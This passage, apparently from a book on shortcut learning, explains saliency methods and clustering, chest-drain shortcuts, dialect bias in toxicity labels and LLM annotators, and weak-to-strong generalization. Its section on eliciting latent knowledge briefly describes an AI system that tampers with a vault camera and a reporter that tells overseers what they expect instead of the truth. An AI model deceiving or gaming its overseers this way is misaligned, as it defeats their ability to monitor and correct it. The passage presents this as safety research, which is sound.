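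Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the score among the inputs, so that the shares add up to the score. It starts at the output and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j

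A unit that fed several others adds up the amounts it receives from them. In the simplest version, unit i's contribution to unit j is i's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to j.

Suppose the score for "horse" is the weighted sum of two inputs. A tag detector has an activity of 4, a horse detector has an activity of 1, and both connections have a weight of 2. The tag contributes 8 and the horse contributes 2, for a score of 10. LRP therefore gives the tag 80% of the relevance and the horse 20%. The gradient is 2 for both, so a gradient map would show them as equally important. Both results are correct, because one more unit of either input would add 2 to the score, but the tag detector is more active than the horse detector in this picture.

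If the classifier outputs "horse" whenever the score is above 5, removing the tag lowers the score to 2 and changes the output, while removing the horse lowers it only to 8 and leaves the output unchanged. When the score is a plain sum, as it is here, an input's relevance is exactly how much the score drops when that input is removed.

Real networks do more than add up their inputs. Suppose the tag contributes 8 and the horse 6, but the output unit is capped at 10. A slight change in either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. LRP divides the score of 10 in the ratio 8 to 6, which gives the tag about 5.7 and the horse about 4.3. The tag gets more than half of the relevance, but without it the score would be 6 and the answer would still be "horse".

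LRP is also a family of rules. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher-vector classifier, they had to spread relevance evenly over small patches, which made its maps coarser. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that nobody has a correct map to check such choices against.

### Sorting the maps into groups

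Looking through thousands of maps is slow, and a person may see only what they expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups.

SpRAy computes an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then applies spectral clustering, which links each map to similar ones and computes numbers called eigenvalues from these links. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

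Suppose nearly all the relevance is in the bottom left corner in 20 of 100 horse maps, and in the middle in the other 80. An average of all 100 maps would make the corner look unimportant. Clustering would put the 20 maps in a separate group, even if nobody knew to look for copyright tags.

SpRAy sorted the relevance maps for the real horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

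SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. The team had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

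SpRAy cannot determine whether a group reflects a shortcut. The hurdles and the tags both formed distinct groups, and a person has to decide whether either belongs to the concept "horse". SpRAy might also miss a shortcut that the model used on every picture, because all the maps could then fall into one group.

### The husky and the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people notice a shortcut when they see an explanation. Their method, LIME, works without access to the model's internals. It alters an input in many ways, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model that approximates the classifier near that input. The features with the largest weights in the linear model form the explanation.

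"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it classified an animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing explanations for the same pictures.

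| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations, although they had other guesses too. Afterwards, almost all of them were persuaded that the classifier used snow. But the experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing explanations, and no group that saw explanations of a good classifier. Some students might have trusted even a good classifier less when asked a second time.

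Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues used artefacts that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier to tell posts in a newsgroup on atheism from posts in one on Christianity. Headers and authors' names often revealed which newsgroup a post came from, and the classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by held-out score would have selected the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two versions usually picked the one that generalised better.

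Those workers had to choose between two classifiers, and they could see that one relied on names and headers. The task is harder for an engineer who has only one model and does not suspect a problem.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that learns to detect the tube can therefore score well on X-rays of already treated patients.

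In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist found the problem by looking through the model's errors, not by using a saliency map. He noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without chest drains. He then labelled the test X-rays for drains and found one in 80% of those with a pneumothorax.

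The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. If all three figures used the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91. The reported figure is lower, so the comparison groups may have differed, and the exact size of the gap between pneumothoraces with and without a drain is uncertain.

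The gap matters because a pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated. The model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and its overall score didn't show this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a hospital or regulator could approve such a model based on its overall score and that patients could be harmed, but they don't document any injury.

Clustering also helped with the pneumothorax X-rays. The team grouped them by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. A person would still have had to recognise what the images in each group had in common.

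A gap in performance could arise even if the model ignored the drains, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder for any model to see. X-rays without a pneumothorax offer a better test, because a drain on those can only mislead the model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes another pneumothorax model, which coding agents developed for clinicians. X-rays with a drain accounted for 40% of its false alarms, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role. The share fell to 19% after work aimed at this problem.

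Later work has supported the original finding and made it a standard test case. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result using drain labels from a second network, which was trained to detect drains using radiologists' reports from a different dataset. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses the drains to test fixes for the shortcut. In its training data, 75% of X-rays with a pneumothorax have a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax have none, while the test set contains all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain equally often. A model that detected only drains would be right 75% of the time on data like the training set and 50% on the test set.

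### Maps that stay the same when the model changes

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

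Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which is based on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back to the pixels. Its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

The results for two other methods depended on how the team compared the maps. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With both methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone judging by eye could have missed that the maps had changed. But when the team distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it, the correlation between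 the old and new maps dropped to zero almost at once.

In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape had determined the answer.

Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Since the edges in a photograph often belong to the main object, a viewer may take highlighted edges as evidence that the model relied on the object.

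This criticism applies to some forms of LRP. In a common type of network, if there are no constant terms, one LRP rule gives the same result as gradient-times-input. In the two-input example, multiplying the gradient of 2 by the activities of 4 and 1 gives 8 and 2, the same values as LRP. Because the map is multiplied by the input, the input's outlines can show through even if the gradient is random. The horse study is less vulnerable to this objection because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures and saw the answers change.

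The replies to the 2018 paper question how much its test can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows that the result depends on the task and the data. When a picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights, and that it mattered how the random numbers were chosen.

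Guided Backpropagation may therefore be more useful than its failure suggested, at least on some tasks. But its map of an ordinary photograph with one main object still doesn't show whether the model relied on that object.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model, found that random weights changed the maps greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a method that converted a network's weights into random speckles would also produce different maps for different weights. Failing the test on a task is a reason to distrust the method on that task, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

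### A shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't already know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. To build in a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

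When a picture contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it if the model relied on it, but they often did so even if the model ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. The team scored how similar each map was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For bone age, gradient maps averaged 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the model that did not. For dogs, the average was lower for the model that relied on the tag, at 0.71 compared with 0.76.

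If no picture in the sample contains the tag, a map cannot highlight it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared the maps of good and bad models on pictures without the tag and concluded that the methods gave no reliable warning. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42, but an engineer who has only the bad model cannot make this comparison.

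The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. A map may highlight the background, but it can't show whether the model responded to the blur or the grass.

The team also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw explanations, others only the predictions, and the team told some of them about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut:

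| Explanation | Not told of shortcuts | Told of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture) | 3 | 3 |
| Influence (the training pictures that most affected the answer) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (tests for a feature that the user names) | 3 | 2 |

The study concludes that none of the explanation methods worked for people who did not know about the shortcut. These people did not clearly reject the bad models, though the explanations may have had some effect. People who saw no explanations gave both good and bad models a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave good models a 4 and bad ones a 3. Those who saw influence explanations gave both a 3, so their lower rating of bad models reflected general doubt. The only group that rejected bad models had heard about shortcuts and used TCAV, which requires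 someone to name the suspected feature first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to score different kinds of explanation on that task. The SpRAy results also support some optimism, because clustering drew attention to the blue strips after people had missed them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested other methods. SpRAy also compared maps from a whole dataset in which the shortcut was present, an advantage their participants lacked, since a person usually looks at only a few maps.

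### Shortcuts in models trained without task labels

Many developers now start from a model that has learned general features from unlabelled data or from pictures with captions, and train only a small classifier on top. The original model can learn shortcuts and pass them to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They used an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar by dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

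One of their examples was PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and their captions. The team used its features to train a classifier for COVID-19. All the COVID X-rays came from a collection on GitHub, while most of the others came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier scored 88.6% on the test set and made no mistakes on the NIH images. It gave false alarms on 40% of the GitHub images without COVID, or about ten errors, as the test set had only 25 such images. The maps traced the similarity between COVID X-rays to text printed on them.

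The team tested a similar shortcut more directly in CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The maps indicated that CLIP relied on a logo when it compared photographs of garbage trucks. A classifier that used CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of vehicle scored 85.0%, but its score fell to 80.5% when the team added a logo to every picture. After the team removed the internal features that responded most to text, the classifier scored 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it.

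The logo hardly affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained without captions. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore attribute the shortcut more to CLIP's training method than to its data, because text inside a picture often helps match the picture to its caption. On photographs of fish, however, all the models responded strongly to the people holding the fish. When the team kept only pictures with people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

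Kauffmann and colleagues also showed how to find a shortcut that has no particular location, such as the blur. They examined a program that detects faulty products by comparing photographs of them with pictures of sound ones. Ordinary relevance maps mostly highlighted the defects but also some of the background. When the team divided the relevance by fineness of detail as well as by location, they found that the background relevance came from very fine patterns. An improved method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such patterns away, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photographs before analysis reversed most of that increase.

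The preprint claims to be the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every anomaly detector it studied, at least in some cases. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) had also reproduced the horse case. Its detector learned to separate PASCAL VOC's horse pictures from ImageNet pictures, and some of its heatmaps highlighted the copyright tag.

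### Confirming a map by editing the picture

A saliency map suggests which region contributed to an output, but confirming this requires changing the region and seeing whether the output changes. The map helps narrow down what to edit. In the horse study, it pointed to a corner that nobody had thought of.

Adding a feature can reveal that a classifier relies on it even when removing the feature doesn't. In the example where the tag contributed 8, the horse contributed 6 and the score was capped at 10, the tag alone produced the answer "horse" because 8 is above the threshold of 5. Removing the tag from a horse picture would leave a score of 6, so the answer would stay the same. An engineer who only removed tags would conclude that they didn't matter, and the classifier would still mistake a sports car with a tag for a horse.

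One edited picture can show that a shortcut exists, but measuring how often it changes the model's answer requires many. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues call this rate the spurious score. They take untagged pictures that the model assigns to other classes, add the tag, and calculate the fraction that switch to the class being tested. If 180 of 200 pictures switch, the score is 0.9. They treated a model as relying on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores for every shortcut and class were below 0.1.

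Edits can also mislead, because a clumsily altered picture may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the tag. Pasting a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place would help rule this out. A chest drain is harder to edit out because it crosses the lung, so the editor has to invent the tissue behind it. A test set in which drains are equally common in patients with and without a pneumothorax avoids retouching, but pneumothoraces with drains may still differ from those without in how easy they are to see.

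## Toxicity classifiers that inherited their annotators' beliefs

Labels for toxic language can be wrong, or at least open to dispute. As with the thousand replies, a held-out test labelled by the same kind of annotator would not reveal those mistakes. The horse photographs were labelled correctly, so engineers could have exposed that shortcut by testing on horse pictures without a watermark.

In African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean only "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. It had learned from the ratings of crowd workers who saw only the text. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and trace the problem to the labels.

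### Dialect in the labels and in the predictions

Sap and colleagues examined two popular collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues built the first in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech. Crowd workers marked each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues, has about 100,000 tweets marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

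Neither collection records a tweet's dialect, so the team estimated it with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had fitted to 60 million tweets with known locations. That model uses US census data to link words with the racial make-up of the places they were posted from. It estimates the probabilities that a new tweet is in AAE and that it is in "white-aligned" English. These estimates are a rough proxy for race, with a correlation of only 0.21 with whether users reported being African American.

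The probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the second. The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets.

| Collection and measure | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson: tweets wrongly predicted "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
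| Founta: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta: tweets wrongly predicted "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows are out of the tweets that annotators had not given that label. On the Davidson collection, the classifier was more accurate on AAE, yet it labelled nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive. Both are possible because the error rates imply that annotators had marked roughly nine in ten AAE tweets "offensive", so a classifier that gave every AAE tweet that label would have been about 90% accurate.

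A difference this large in how often the label occurs would produce unequal false alarms even if every label were right. The difference may partly come from how Davidson's team found the tweets, since they searched for hateful terms. But the false-alarm rate doesn't count mistakes that the classifier shares with the annotators. If the annotators wrongly marked "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive, a classifier that does the same is scored as correct.

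To avoid relying on these labels, Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets and compared the average probabilities. The Davidson classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier gave "abusive" an average of 24.6% for AAE tweets and 11.4% for white-aligned ones. The gap for "offensive" was smaller on tweets by people who had reported their race, at 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

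These gaps amount to bias only if AAE tweets are not, on average, more toxic than others. The team states this assumption and adds that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. They tested whether any single word was responsible by removing the tweets that contained each word in turn. Almost all the correlations remained, but this doesn't rule out the combined effect of many swear words.

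In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Davidson and Weber had helped to build the 2017 collection.

Better sampling can fix some biases in toxicity data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts 2018 research showing that a classifier can learn to treat words for social groups as signs of toxicity when those words appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. Engineers can weaken that link by adding harmless comments that contain the words. Adding AAE tweets would not help in the same way if the same annotators labelled them.

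### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues also ran an experiment on the labelling. They collected five new ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, using different workers for each condition. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

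| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information lowered the ratings on the first question by more than chance would explain, but only the author's race did so on the second. Since the tweets were the same throughout, part of the original "offensive" rate came from what the annotators knew rather than from the text.

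The experiment doesn't establish which ratings were right. The added instructions also told workers that some words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example that is harmless in AAE. Workers may have learned something true about the dialect, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected. Sap and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people adjust their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced.

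### What the annotators believed

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied which annotators give which ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts of three kinds: anti-Black statements in standard English, harmless-looking posts in AAE, and posts with swear words. They then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

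Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which means the two scores share about 26% of their variation. Annotators who thought hate speech does serious harm tended to rate the same posts as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45.

For the AAE posts, the link was far weaker. Racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, which explains less than 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with rating them as offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of them also vulgar. Conservative and traditionalist annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive, but the correlation between racist beliefs and these ratings was just short of statistical significance.

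The abstract of *Annotators with Attitudes* reports the results for anti-Black posts and for AAE in one sentence without giving the effect sizes, and later accounts such as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* do the same. The results are strong evidence about which annotators overlook racism but only weak evidence about which annotators penalise the dialect. Unfamiliarity with AAE, which the questionnaires did not measure, could explain over-labelling at least as well as hostility.

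The team also checked whether Perspective API's scores resembled some annotators' ratings more than others'. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who believe there is one correct way to use English. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues call this a pilot study. It compares the detector with their own participants, not the people who labelled its training data, so it can't show whose beliefs the detector learned.

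### The same pattern in LLM annotators

An LLM can label toxicity without training on a toxicity dataset, but it may still share the biases of that dataset's annotators. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages, each written in both standard American English and AAE with the same content. Eighteen of the models called the AAE versions toxic more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. All 19 judged them angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine.

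The main doubt about the Twitter studies is that the AAE tweets might really have been more hostile, and using matched messages removes it. But Törnberg constructed the pairs himself from a list of documented features of the dialect, and real messages may contain fewer of them. Also, 20% to 25% of the three Gemini models' answers were missing, mostly because the models refused questions about negative traits, and the analysis excluded those cases.

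An audit that tests only names could miss this dialect bias. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average. When he changed the dialect and left out names, all 19 rated the AAE version as less employable, by 30.5 points. He suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that outsiders test for most often.

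Researchers usually validate an LLM annotator by comparing its labels with human ones on a small sample. Törnberg thinks this is unlikely to reveal these effects. If 20 texts in a sample of 200 are in African American English, a gap of 9 percentage points changes about two labels. If the human annotators share the bias, it raises the LLM's apparent accuracy.

Better instructions may not be enough to correct an LLM's toxicity errors. Casanova and colleagues tried over three turns, adding worked examples, the official definition and a request to reconsider. The share of errors corrected rose from 7.5% after the first turn to only 18.7% after the third. The study covered errors of all kinds, not specifically those about dialect.

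The bias also occurs in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared texts in African American Language, their term for the dialect, with versions in mainstream English. Reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the dialect texts, and often scored those texts lower. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in the dialect, so a chatbot trained on their scores could learn to reply in mainstream English too.

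In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a conventional classifier that is still widely used, scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. He argues that the greater harm comes from the threshold that people set. For example, a post that scores 0.6 is removed only if a moderator has decided to delete everything above a threshold such as 0.5.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

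A model trained on faulty labels doesn't necessarily repeat every error. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmless tweets containing the phrase "his ass", and annotators mistakenly mark a random 20% of them "offensive". If nothing in the text distinguishes the mislabelled tweets from the rest, a classifier makes the fewest training errors by labelling all 1,000 harmless, which is correct.

Now suppose that 60% of annotators read the phrase as an insult. About 600 of the tweets are labelled "offensive", and the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels calls all 1,000 offensive. The classifier is then wrong about every tweet, although the annotators were wrong about only 60% of them. More labels from the same annotators would only make the pattern clearer.

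Majority voting also reduces scattered errors but reinforces a misreading that most annotators are likely to make. If five annotators each err independently on 20% of tweets, the majority errs on about 6%. If each independently has a 60% chance of misreading this phrase, the majority misreads it about 68% of the time.

Random labelling errors can harm a model in practice. In a small dataset they may form a pattern by chance, and a large network can memorise individual wrong labels. More data and less memorisation reduce these problems, but neither helps when most annotators make the same error.

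### Reporting what is true or predicting what a person would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. A plan that tampers with the camera could look good while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the camera's picture correctly.

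The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Engineers train it on simple situations where people are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. The two agree in simple situations, but if the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and the question is whether the diamond is present, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

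If the people who wrote the training answers made any mistakes, the human simulator has the lower error because it reproduces them. Similarly, length fitted the labels better than quality did in the thousand replies. Even if the people made no mistakes, the two reporters would tie, and nobody knows in advance which of them training would produce. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible case in which a method fails, so their argument shows that this training can't be relied on, not that it usually produces a human simulator.

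In toxicity labelling, the direct translator would be a model that uses what it has learned about AAE to recognise a harmless idiom. The human simulator would be a model that predicts how a typical crowd worker would rate the idiom, and it would score better on held-out labels from such workers. The comparison is limited because Christiano and colleagues chose questions about plain facts, such as where a diamond is. Whether a remark is toxic depends partly on how people take it, so what people would say is sometimes part of the answer.

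### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far models copy a flawed labeller. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the person, they used a small language model:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, with mistakes. This was the weak supervisor.
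2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. This gave the ceiling.

They reported the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

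Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

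The team argues that a large model has already learned much about these tasks from its original training text, so the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. To strengthen this effect, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method made little difference, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

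The students did copy some mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisor on noticeably more questions than it got right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and a student agrees with it on 75%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%. Some of those could be hard questions that both models would have missed anyway. The change in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language datasets and 5 on chatbot preferences, but finding the peak requires the true labels.

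Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the team because larger models have more capacity to fit any pattern. In a few settings with the confidence term, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels it had trained on. Preliminary experiments with artificial errors suggested that students improve more on their supervisor when its errors are hard to imitate.

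That last finding makes the results less encouraging for toxicity labels, because "mark this dialect as offensive" is a simple rule, whereas a small model's mistakes are irregular. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably understand human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's. The confidence term also relies on the student's own concept being sound. Törnberg's results suggest that on AAE it often isn't, since the LLMs he tested penalised the dialect without any toxicity dataset to learn from.

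The GPT-4-era experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but later theory supports part of their account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on a student's classification error. The student is limited mainly by the quality of its supervisor and by the training objective of matching that supervisor. The supervisor's stated confidence also has to be reliable, and the student should not train for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The result depends on those assumptions because a student could also disagree with its supervisor by adding a prejudice of its own.

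### When annotators disagree

Toxicity may have no correct labels like those used for comparison in the weak-to-strong experiments, so some researchers object to treating every departure from a single answer as an error. In the 2019 experiment on dialect, two workers agreed 74% of the time on whether a tweet offended them personally, but much of that agreement would occur by chance. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30.

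Most toxicity datasets reduce such ratings to one label per text. Sap, Card and colleagues used the majority label for each tweet in the Davidson collection and dropped ties, so their classifier never trained on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly. *Annotators with Attitudes* calls majority votes inadequate for this task and recommends modelling the spread of ratings.

One way to do this is to keep every rating and train on the proportions. If three of five annotators call a tweet toxic, a majority vote records 1, while the proportion is q = 0.6. Training then minimises

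−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

where p is the model's predicted probability of "toxic". This is lowest when p equals q, so the model learns to predict 0.6 for such tweets and can distinguish a divisive tweet from one that everybody condemns.

Proportions still don't show who disagreed. In the second study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, each post had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Suppose two posts each get two votes for "toxic", one post from a conservative and a liberal, and the other from both Black annotators. Both proportions are 0.33, but the second post may contain an insult that only its targets recognised. To preserve that difference, a dataset has to record which annotator gave which rating, and a model has to predict ratings for individuals or groups. A platform can then choose whose judgement should count for a particular decision,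 instead of counting every annotator equally as a majority vote does.

Whether disagreement between annotators is information or error depends on the intended concept. *Annotators with Attitudes* asked for personal perceptions and gave no definition of toxicity, so two people could differ without either being wrong. If the instructions define toxicity as an attack on a person or group, someone who marks "I saw his ass yesterday" as toxic has misread the sentence, and keeping that rating leaves an error in the data. Many datasets gave annotators detailed definitions, but classifiers trained on some of them still over-flagged AAE.

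Keeping all the labels also doesn't correct a belief that nearly all the annotators share. If nine in ten annotators misread an idiom, the model learns a probability of 0.9 instead of the label "toxic", and a moderation system with a threshold of 0.5 removes the post either way. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who speak or understand AAE, which would change the ratings themselves.

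## Essay scoring by people and machines trained to a rubric

The labels in many toxicity datasets reflect whatever the annotators believed. Exam boards try to avoid this by training markers on a rubric until they give an essay roughly the same score. However, the markers may come to agree by scoring something easier to see than good writing, such as length, and software trained on their scores would then learn to score essays the same way.

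### How markers learn a scale

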